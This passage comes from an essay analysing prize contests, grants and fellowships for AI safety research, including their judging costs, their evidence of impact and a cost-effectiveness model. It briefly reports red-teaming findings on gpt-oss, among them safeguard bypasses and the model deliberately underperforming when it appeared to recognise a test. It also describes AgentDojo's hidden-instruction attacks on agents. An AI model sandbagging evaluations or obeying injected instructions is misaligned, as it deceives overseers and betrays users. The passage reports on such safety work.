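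The organisers replied that they had picked some of the few people who had thought hard about these problems, and that nobody had defined the problems well enough to score entries precisely. Both sides have a point, because the people who know most about a question in a small field often share assumptions about it, while outside judges may not recognise a good answer.

*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions and seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000. It also lists six honourable mentions of $1,000 each, although its summary gives the number as five.

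The judges' comments suggest that they were rewarding different things. One $11,000 prize went to a proposal on goal misgeneralisation because its author showed an unusually good understanding of the problem, although the judge John Wentworth called the proposal itself not particularly promising. Maximilian Snyder won another $11,000 for a proof about shutdown.

Snyder's proof concerns two rules that seem sensible for an AI that should pursue its task without caring whether people shut it down:

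- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI prefers the one with the higher average value.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI prefers that action.

An AI can't always follow both rules. The numbers in this example show why.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
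| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 9 | 8.6 |
| D | 90% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |

A is better than B whether or not shutdown happens, so the AI must prefer A to B. B and C carry the same chance of shutdown, but B has the higher average, so the AI must prefer B to C. In the same way, it must prefer C to D, and D to A. These preferences form a circle, so any solution to the shutdown problem has to break at least one of the rules.

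Anyone can check a proof like this, so the panel only had to decide whether it was important. Soares, one of the judges, expected it to be useful for analysing proposed solutions. An advantage of a panel is that it can judge results the organisers didn't anticipate. They couldn't have written a scoring program for this one in advance because they didn't know that anyone would submit it.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy held a contest for arguments that might change its views about how soon transformative AI could arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries. The six winners received a total of $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). They included an essay on what financial markets imply about AI timelines and one disputing an analogy between AI and human evolution. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews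 Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

Unlike most panel-judged contests, this one had an obvious measure of success: whether the judges changed their minds. Before the contest, their estimates of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%. Open Philanthropy could have asked the judges for the same estimates after they read the entries.

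When readers asked what had changed, Open Philanthropy replied that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views much as a group. A small change could still be worth $225,000 to a foundation that makes much larger grants, but that is hard to tell without the later estimates. Some readers took the sceptical winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. It explained that it had asked for challenges to its views, so sceptical winners were to be expected.

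### Whether the prizes caused the work

Entrants and potential entrants to the AI Alignment Prize disagreed about its effect. One entrant said that without the prize they would probably have written an essay on their research agenda much later or not at all, because they didn't usually publish work without substantial theorems. Another person thought about writing more for the prize but didn't. A third lost interest after the first round because it seemed that most winners would have done the work anyway.

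One reader noticed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have the financial support to concentrate on it. A third-round winner replied that they had developed their idea in their spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and unrelated research. But they had done this work for a research centre application and a statistics project, so they probably didn't need the prize.

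These comments show that the prize affected at least one person's plans, but a handful of volunteers in an online discussion can't show how common that was. A survey of all the entrants, which one commenter suggested, would have been better.

Some winners cared more about recognition than money, as with the medals for farm machinery. Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, said so in a comment on the *Announcement* of the results. When the Alignment Research Center announced the ELK prize, it also gave four people between $1,000 and $5,000 each for proposals they had already made. Small early payments like these could encourage more work, even though they reward finished work.

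A defender of the AI Alignment Prize argued that it was reasonable to pay established researchers at first, because others would start six-month projects only once they trusted that the prizes would continue. That is plausible, but the organisers announced one round at a time and stopped after about a year, so they never tested it.

SafeBench was a contest for new benchmarks for measuring AI safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it received nearly 100 submissions and awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

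The contest opened on 25 March 2024. Under the rules in *$250K in Prizes*, entrants could submit a paper they had already written if they published it after that date. A team could therefore have finished a benchmark in February, published it in April and won. Another posting of *$250K in Prizes* set the deadline for 25 February 2025.

At least one first-prize winner, AgentDojo, was already public well before that deadline. It tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the data the agents read. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition* mentions that AgentDojo's developers had presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2024. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that also won first prize, had already been useful to the American and British AI safety institutes and to Anthropic when the Center for AI Safety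 announced the awards.

Early publication suggests that researchers had good reasons to build these benchmarks without the prize, including conference papers and interest from AI companies. It doesn't prove that the prize had no effect, because a team could have heard about the contest in March and started then. The contest paid an average of $31,250 per winning benchmark. If only two of the eight existed because of the prize, each additional benchmark cost $125,000. In practice the contest was close to a retroactive prize, though it may still have brought the other six more users, and its rules required public code and data by default.

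The AI Alignment Awards gave $6,000 to a paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who had used language models to generate 154 datasets for testing other models. Perez had advised the contest, so only the other three shared the money. A chance at $2,000 each is unlikely to have motivated such a large project.

Open Philanthropy rated work from outside its own contest most highly, a Forecasting Research Institute report on a 2022 forecasting tournament. It gave the institute a separate $75,000 for the report and described the results as the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The tournament had finished before the contest opened. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament specifically, but it later recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research.

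### The cost of judging

Panel judging takes a lot of time because someone has to read every entry, including the bad ones. The table shows the estimated workload, assuming three hours of judges' time per entry, including discussion and any feedback.

| Contest | Entries | Paid | Paid per entry | Judging time at three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, all rounds | About 99 | $60,000 | $606 | 297 hours |
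| ELK prize | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 | 591 hours |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | About $66,000 | $559 | 354 hours |
| Worldviews contest | 135 | $225,000 | $1,667 | 405 hours |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | About $2,500 | About 300 hours |

On this assumption, the five contests used about 1,950 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. If ARC's researchers value their time at $100 an hour, judging the ELK prize cost about $59,000, or 22% of what it paid out. These researchers were also among the people best placed to work on ELK.

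Organisers tend to underestimate how long judging takes. *Impactful Forecasting Prize Results and Reflections* describes a small contest where judging took longer than planned because the entries were longer than expected and the organisers realised after starting that they needed to refine the criteria. Changing criteria at that point is also unfair to entrants who wrote for the original ones.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Judges Reflections* describes the same problem in a far larger competition, for a $100 million grant, with 801 submissions and 413 judges. The foundation asked each judge to read at least ten proposals, enough for each proposal to be read about five times. Judges commonly complained that the foundation had underestimated the time needed, and some worried about whether they were applying the criteria fairly.

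Checkable results reduce the work of judging but don't eliminate it. In 2025, OpenAI ran a red-teaming challenge for its open-weight model gpt-oss on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Durner, a participant, reports that the challenge drew more than 600 submissions and that volunteers from leading AI companies served as jurors. Durner's findings included ways around the model's safeguards, leaks of information from documents supplied to the model, and cases where the model deliberately underperformed when it appeared to recognise a test.

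A juror can rerun a submission's prompts to check whether the failure is real, but deciding which of 600 submissions matters most takes judgement. If two jurors each spent half an hour on every submission, they would need 600 hours in total.

The AI Alignment Awards planned to have students judge the first round, which saves senior researchers' time. But it also means that the least experienced judges decide which unusual ideas the experts see.

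### How judging errors weaken the incentive

Suppose that two people enter a contest and the judge picks the better entry with probability q. The better entry wins with probability q and the worse one with probability 1 − q. Someone who improves their entry enough to overtake their rival's therefore raises their chance of winning by

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

This difference is 1 if the judge always picks the better entrant and 0 if the judge picks at random, in which case entrants gain nothing by doing better work. The table shows the effect on a $10,000 prize.

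| Chance of picking the better entry | 2q − 1 | Reward for being better | Prize needed to make that reward $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 77% | 0.54 | $5,400 | About $18,500 |
| 60% | 0.20 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 0 | $0 | No prize is large enough |

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If the labels are correct, human judges would preserve about half of the reward for quality, and the best model only a fifth.

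But the labels are also expert opinion, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose the labels and a typical human judge are each right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77. This gives q ≈ 0.87, and the reward shrinks only to 73% of its full value. But experts who share a mistaken idea about what makes good research will agree with each other and still be wrong. Judges who agree with the labels 77% of the time could therefore be more or less accurate than the simple calculation suggests.

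Using more judges helps if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three judges, each right 77% of the time, would be right about 87% of the time, but would take three times as much judging time. The gain is smaller if the judges come from the same small community, which is another reason to take the criticism of the AI Alignment Awards panel seriously.

The language models' results weigh against Delaney's hope that AI could soon take over much of the judging. The best model scored 60%, but with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be close to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

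Combining several models may not help much either. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' preferences with the future directions proposed in 19 machine learning papers, without assuming that the proposed directions were right. In 80 comparisons, some models consistently preferred other directions, and the models shared some of these preferences. Several models on a panel could therefore make the same mistake. Entrants could also revise their drafts until the same models approved, without making the research any better.

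Unreliable judging also weakens a prize's main advantage, which is that strong researchers enter and weak ones stay out. With the $156,000 prize from the earlier example, a weak researcher might have to spend $50,000 to compete against one strong rival. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the weak researcher can expect to win about $36,000 and should stay out. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the expected winnings rise to about $62,000, so entering becomes worthwhile and the judge has another weak entry to read.

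## What safety grants and fellowships have bought

Like contest judges, grantmakers depend on expert opinion, but they have less evidence because they choose before anyone has done the work. They can follow what their grantees do afterwards, though safety funders have published little about what they observed.

### How funders choose and pay

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in 2026, was a charitable fund that made small grants, mostly for AI safety in its later years. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each, according to a report by its managers, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). It accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond.

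Thomas Larsen, one of the managers, asked whether a project would help if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed. Four researchers wanted $167,480 to build on a method for finding where a language model represents whether a statement is true. Larsen doubted that the project could solve the wider problem, because the method would stop working once developers trained a model against it. The four also had no established research record. But they had done reasonable work in a fellowship and had strong references, so Larsen supported the grant.

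The managers sometimes recorded what an applicant would do without the money, which is needed to estimate how much progress a grant added. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study the inner workings of a small decision-making model. Larsen expected that without the grant, Bloom would look for other funding and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen thought such jobs were generally more productive than independent research and encouraged Bloom to apply for them. So the grant was most useful if nobody hired Bloom, which Larsen considered likely because the jobs are so competitive.

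The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a more elaborate process for its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives the total funding as £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

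At most 7.5% of applicants got a grant. If applying and reviewing cost 13% of the money awarded, as Pollitt and colleagues found in other British schemes, the round used about £3.5 million worth of people's time. The figure could be lower because most applicants never had to write a full proposal.

The Alignment Project attracted established researchers from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Grants can reach outsiders whom a contest would miss. The InnoCentive study found that outsiders often win contests, but senior professors with laboratories and students to support seem unlikely to work for months for a chance at a $5,000 prize.

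It is too early to judge the 60 projects by their results. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, recipients get computing and advice from AISI's researchers as well as money, so the full cost is higher than £27 million. AISI first said it would open another round in summer 2026, then said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how researchers work hard on one grant to win the next, and uncertainty about future rounds weakens that incentive.

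A fund for research on the safety of interacting AI agents uses that incentive more directly. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from several funders, with awards due in autumn 2026. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally pays for one year at a time and decides on the next payment after reading a progress report. A team with an unpromising first year could therefore lose the second year's money but would keep what it had already received. Schmidt Sciences makes exceptions for universities that can't hire people without several years of guaranteed funding.

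The multi-agent fund also asks applicants why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. This is a direct but weak check on whether a grant would produce progress that would not happen otherwise, since applicants have a strong incentive to say that nobody else will do the work.

The largest of these grants was $160 million, which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded in 2026 to Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent. In 2024 Coefficient Giving funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) The Resolution grant is about 13 times the 2024 figure, and more than 500 times what ARC paid out in the ELK prize.

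Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment, or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. These conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but they don't make any part of the grant a prize, because they don't depend on research results. Resolution could collect the full amount without solving anything, or make an important discovery with a small team and never qualify for the rest.

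The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. That avoids the wasted work of hundreds of failed applications, but it leaves a funder little time to find out whether someone else could do the work better. The base also includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other people's research, so some of the money will go through a second round of selection.

### Following up old grants

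The most useful published check on older safety grants is Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere searched online for what the fund's grantees had done in the two or more years since they received their money, and rated 23 grants.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
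| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes had also gone well, the share would be 74%. Those six received more than a third of the money, so the missing information matters a lot. Sempere first took a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but then followed up on some grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

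The ratings compare each grant's results with what Sempere expected, so they don't measure how much progress the grant caused. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His nine videos over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. But Miles was also getting about $12,000 a year from supporters and might have made many of the videos anyway. Sempere adds that nobody knows whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors.

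Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better than those who hadn't. Sempere suggests a model in which people start by working for free, show that they can do the work, and get paid later. That would help funders choose people who are likely to succeed, but newcomers would bear much of the early risk, as contest entrants do.

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because a negative review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders can't check most of the ratings. Failed contests are more visible than failed grants. Anyone can see, for example, that two of Jane Street's models went unsolved. In the period that Bergal and colleagues cover, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly.

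The LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Sempere's ratings cover about 3% of them. One of the fund's managers expected to examine past results mainly when the same people applied again. A new application gives the manager a good reason to examine the earlier work carefully, but this approach misses everyone who leaves the field or finds another funder.

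*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, an outside review by Giving What We Can, looked mainly at how the LTFF made its decisions. It found that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process but needed to record its reasoning better and reply faster. Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF to donors partly because it knew of no clearly better option in the area. It spent an average of only ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed that year.

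Some people in the field think donors shouldn't expect much more. In a discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, which examines a $100,000 grant for a video game, a commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure objected to the idea that donors could expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. GiveWell evaluates charities in global health, where researchers can measure effects such as deaths prevented. The commenter is right that nobody can measure the value of safety research this way, but a funder could still find out whether its grantees finished their projects, published anything and stayed in the field. At four hours per grant and $50 an hour, checking all 820 LTFF grants would have cost about $164,000, or 0.5% of the money awarded.

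The LTFF closed because its part-time managers wanted to do other things. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also mentions legal difficulties with unusual grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies. EA Funds gave the replacement a new name, the Transformative AI Fund, because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can likewise decided that its assessment of the old fund could not apply to the new one. It approached eight grantmakers and evaluators about reviews in 2026, but only a nuclear weapons policy fund was available and ready (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

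One disadvantage of grants that rely on individual judgement is that a new grantmaker has to build a record from the beginning, whereas another organiser can reuse a contest's scoring program after the original team leaves. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing and a few to produce enough to make up for the rest. It has promised to publish regular reports, initially every quarter, that include assessments of impact.

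### What fellowships produce

Fellowships have produced better data, because participants who finish together are easier to track. AI Safety Camp puts people interested in safety into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which tracked 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting work on their camp projects. Arb then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

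Eight out of 101 is 7.9%, but with so few people the uncertainty range is about 4% to 15%. Arb settled on 5–10% and assumed 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which works out to $6,000 to $60,000 per additional researcher. The $12,000 to $30,000 range in Arb's summary excludes the most optimistic and most pessimistic combinations.

These figures probably make the camp look too cheap. Arb acknowledges that the participants were already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field without the camp. Only four of the 24 people who answered Arb's survey said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody else among the 249 participants would have said so, the rate would be 1.6%. The budget also leaves out participants' time. If 100 people each contributed 100 hours, valued at $50 an hour, that would add $500,000 a year to the cost, or $50,000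 to $100,000 per additional researcher.

MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, costs far more per person. Ryan Kidd, speaking for MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS offered fellows in its ten-week autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. Fellows work with mentors from AI companies and research organisations.

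MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers, who have co-written over 200 papers. At $40,800 each, 500 fellows would cost $20.4 million, or about $100,000 per paper. This is a rough guide, since earlier fellows may have cost less and some papers would have appeared anyway. MATS also reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security.

In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, making 78% altogether. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were.

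Among the respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This combined figure is hard to use because "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. People who enjoyed a fellowship may also give it too much credit. MATS warns that the 123 alumni who answered a later survey were mainly the engaged and successful ones, and that their views of the programme's effect on them are subjective.

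Anthropic's fellowship costs even more, about $127,000 per fellow. At that rate, the six fellows who worked on Gema and colleagues' paper would cost about $760,000, though they may also have worked on other projects. The number of fellows Anthropic later hires would be a particularly poor measure of the programme's effect, because the company chooses fellows who resemble the people it wants to hire.

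### Selection or training

A programme that accepts only people who are already likely to succeed will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process (2026). Many applicants were clearly committed already. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of them had applied before.

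Fellows' applications also help predict who will publish. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model used information such as education, technical background and coding-test scores. About three times out of four, it ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't. This figure is probably too high, because MATS built and tested the model on the same small groups. Still, it suggests that differences between fellows before they arrived account for part of the difference in their output.

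Applications were much less useful for predicting how mentors would rate fellows. They explained about a quarter or less of the variation in ratings in two of the three cohorts studied, and about a third in the other. A timed coding test predicted who got into the programme but had essentially no relationship with mentors' ratings. Mentors rated only people MATS had accepted, so these results don't show that its selection is useless. The test might still distinguish strong applicants from very weak ones. But the results suggest that choosing among good applicants involves a lot of luck.

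That luck could help researchers measure the programme's effect. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026, and many of them were probably almost as strong as those who got offers. MATS could follow both groups for two years, as Jacob and Lefgren did with applicants just above and below the NIH funding line. The table shows how to interpret the result if 80% of fellows stayed in AI safety.

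| Waitlisted applicants working in AI safety | Difference made by the programme | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 percentage points | $81,600 |
| 60% | 20 percentage points | $204,000 |
| 75% | 5 percentage points | $816,000 |

One cohort would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, if MATS could trace nearly everyone. The estimate would need adjusting because some waitlisted people would later get a place and the two groups would not be perfectly matched. It would still be far better evidence than asking alumni whether they found the programme useful.

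A single MATS place costs more than the camp's estimated $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher, so MATS can't match the camp on that measure. To justify the higher cost, MATS fellows would have to become better researchers than the camp's participants or do more useful work during the programme. Both are plausible, since fellows spend ten weeks doing full-time research with a mentor, but Arb didn't measure the quality of the researchers the camp produced.

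### What prizewinners did next

The same question of selection applies to prizewinners' careers. Alexander Turner won prizes in the last two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, including a $7,500 first prize for a way of discouraging AI systems from having large side effects. Turner then received LTFF grants, starting in 2019. Bergal and colleagues list $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, $31,500 in 2022 and $220,000 for a full year's work in 2023, as well as $115,411 for a team that Turner led. Turner later joined Google DeepMind.

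The prize may have helped the fund notice Turner, but it didn't start Turner's career in safety. Turner had developed the third-round entry for an application to a research centre, so Turner already wanted to enter the field. The grants paid for Turner's time over several years, which the prize could not do.

The grants to Turner also show that a grantmaker can back a person without sharing their views. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grants, disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's research. Habryka still thought they were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka could reach that view only by following Turner's work over time. A contest judge who saw one entry would have had much less evidence to outweigh the same doubts.

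Vanessa Kosoy, the other third-round winner, offers the best evidence that the prize made a difference. As noted earlier, Kosoy credited the prize for an essay setting out a research agenda based on learning theory. The LTFF later gave Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of two years' pay for work on that agenda, after a similar grant in 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. So the prize probably caused the essay, while grants and an employer paid for the research that followed. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who shared the other first prize in the fourth round, already worked at the institute.

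Jacob Hilton was already a researcher at OpenAI when he won a prize in ARC's ELK contest, and he later joined ARC. The contest gave ARC a good look at his thinking, but ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI, so Hilton and ARC could easily have found each other without it.

Sam Marks is a better candidate for someone a contest discovered. Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics, won $20,000, the largest award in the first batch ARC announced. Marks went on to study how language models represent true and false statements, which is close to the subject of the contest, and then joined Anthropic to work on alignment. The contest may have drawn Marks into AI safety, but Marks may also have decided to move into the field before entering.

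The organisers of these contests don't appear to have published any follow-up of first-time entrants, so nobody knows how many stayed in the field. A few famous winners can't show this, because people remember the entrants who did well. The steep fall in entries to the AI Alignment Prize suggests that most of its early entrants didn't come back, but they may have either continued their research elsewhere or given up.

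ARC could use Arb's method to answer the question for its own contest. The first 30 proposals came from 25 people. If the same ratio held for all 197, about 164 people entered, and ARC paid out roughly $1,700 per entrant. Arb's summary range for AI Safety Camp is $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. The $274,000 in prizes would have to bring in nine additional researchers (6% of entrants) to match the upper end of that range, or 23 (14%) to match the lower end. Either figure is possible, and the contest also produced some useful ideas.

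### Salary, mentoring and time

| Programme | Sponsor's cost per participant | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | About $1,700 | A problem to work on and a chance of a prize |
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 | A mentor and a project team |
| MATS | $40,800 | Full-time research, pay, computing, housing and a mentor |
| Anthropic's fellowship | About $127,000 | Four months of pay, computing and a mentor |

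A contest costs little per participant largely because it doesn't pay most people for their time, which excludes those who can't afford to work for nothing. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so many of the others presumably needed at least some money. Habryka used 30% below a person's potential industry salary as a guide to what LTFF grantees should receive, to keep talented people from leaving for industry without attracting those who only wanted easy money. A one-off prize of $5,000 or $10,000 can't replace that income for long.

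Contests also offer little mentoring. In the same survey, 72% of alumni called mentoring the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same about the other fellows. Contest entrants can discuss a problem online, but competing gives them a reason to hold back. ELK entrants could at least learn from ARC's published counterexamples. One wrote that they had spent a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere, but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

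After reading entrants' comments, one of the AI Alignment Prize's organisers similarly concluded that beginners need gradual rewards instead of one high-stakes prize, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. After the ELK contest, the LTFF paid for a retreat where winners could meet each other and professional researchers. The grant had to supply contacts that a fellowship would normally include. Bergal and colleagues give the retreat's cost as $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in another.

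Mentors are scarce. Participants in the discussion about the AI Alignment Prize thought that most people who were able to mentor newcomers were already doing so, and that mentoring took time from their own research. MATS had room for only about one in 18 of its applicants in summer 2026. A contest can let every applicant try a real research problem, including those whose applications look weak. A timed coding test predicted mentors' ratings poorly, so a good contest entry might be a better sign of research ability. MATS could test this by asking applicants about past contest results and comparing the answers with mentors' later ratings.

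## A model that compares a contest with a funded researcher

Dollars per dataset and dollars per new researcher can't be compared directly, but one published model puts a safety contest and a funded researcher in the same unit. In July 2023, a team working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, which compares the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge with paying one scientist or one doctoral student to study trojans. The team estimated that the contest produced more than twice as much research per dollar as the scientist and 11 times as much as the student.

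The Center doesn't appear to have published a revised version, so these are historical estimates. They are also not independent, because Dan Hendrycks, one of the contest's organisers, gave the team high-level guidance. The team asked people who had run the programmes for their beliefs, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent and to fit the views of the Center's staff. The team says it chose most assumptions "second-hand following a short moment of thought".

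### What a QARY measures

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at their most productive. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is an AI model's ability to resist inputs designed to fool it.

The model weights research on other topics by its relevance compared with adversarial robustness research. A topic has a relevance of 10 if the Center would give up ten hours of adversarial robustness research for one hour on that topic. The Center gave trojans a relevance of 10 and gave 100 to power aversion, which means training AI systems not to seek power.

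The QARYs that one participant produces over a career are

QARYs = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ labour × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still being in AI dt.

Type is the weight for the person's job, such as engineer or professor. The quantities inside the integral can change from year to year, and the integral adds them up over 60 years. The benefit is the difference between this total with the programme and without it. Dividing the benefit by the budget in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

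The team starts with a simple case in which a $100,000 programme reaches 100 average scientists whose work has no relevance to safety, and gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Each scientist adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

### From 1,800 to 390

The team built the estimate for the contest in four stages.

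| Stage | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and number of entrants | 120 | 1,800 |
| Type of researcher | 45 | 690 |
| Ability and relevance | 360 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 26 | 390 |

The budget is $65,000. Prizes take $50,000, fixed costs such as designing the task take $12,000, and most of the rest pays for work that grows with the number of entries, such as judging. In the model, the number of entrants depends on the average prize money per person, which falls as more people enter, so the turnout estimate is the number at which the two are consistent. Each entrant still adds 0.6 QARYs at this stage, so a benefit of 120 QARYs implies 200 entrants. That is realistic, since 70 teams submitted something to the real contest and 200 people would make about three per team.

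The model then weights people by job. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. Students' average weight rises to 0.67 once they graduate, because some become scientists or professors. A 5% chance of becoming a professor would add 0.5 by itself. The team expected many of the contest's entrants to be engineers, so after weighting, the 200 people count as about 75 scientists.

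These weights count against the outsiders whom contests are good at reaching. In the QARY model, most of the programmers' hours in the immunology contest would count a tenth as much as a scientist's, however good their programs were.

In the third stage, the team gave all entrants average ability and estimated how the contest changes what they work on. It guessed that the scientists, professors and students would have spent half their research time on trojans anyway, and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1. That gives an average relevance of 5.05. During the contest everyone works on trojans, so relevance rises to 10. Afterwards, 2% of their research moves to trojans for good, while the engineers go back to whatever they were doing before. The new average is

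0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15.

Half of that 2% was already going to trojans, so only 1% of research time changes topic. Among 200 people, that equals two switching for the rest of their careers, or fewer because the engineers don't switch. The gain of about 0.1 a year is still ten times the 0.01 in the simple case, which is the main reason the benefit rises from 45 to 360 QARYs.

The last stage brings the benefit down to 26, mostly through discounting. The team treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. At that rate, 60 years of research are worth

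∫₀⁶⁰ 0.8^t dt ≈ 4.5 years.

Discounting everything this way would cut 360 QARYs to about 27. The published figure is slightly lower because people also leave AI research or work below their peak, although discounting barely reduces the value of the work they do during the contest.

The case for a 20% discount is that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence. The team suggests that if research on the inner workings of models had started a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. Safety research has kept growing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 620 full-time technical staff, more than the 484 an earlier model had predicted for that year. But this doesn't show that an extra early researcher causes the field to grow, which the case for the discount depends on. The team also acknowledges the opposite view,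 that later research should count for more because the most useful safety work will need more advanced models.

### The scientist and the student

| Programme | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
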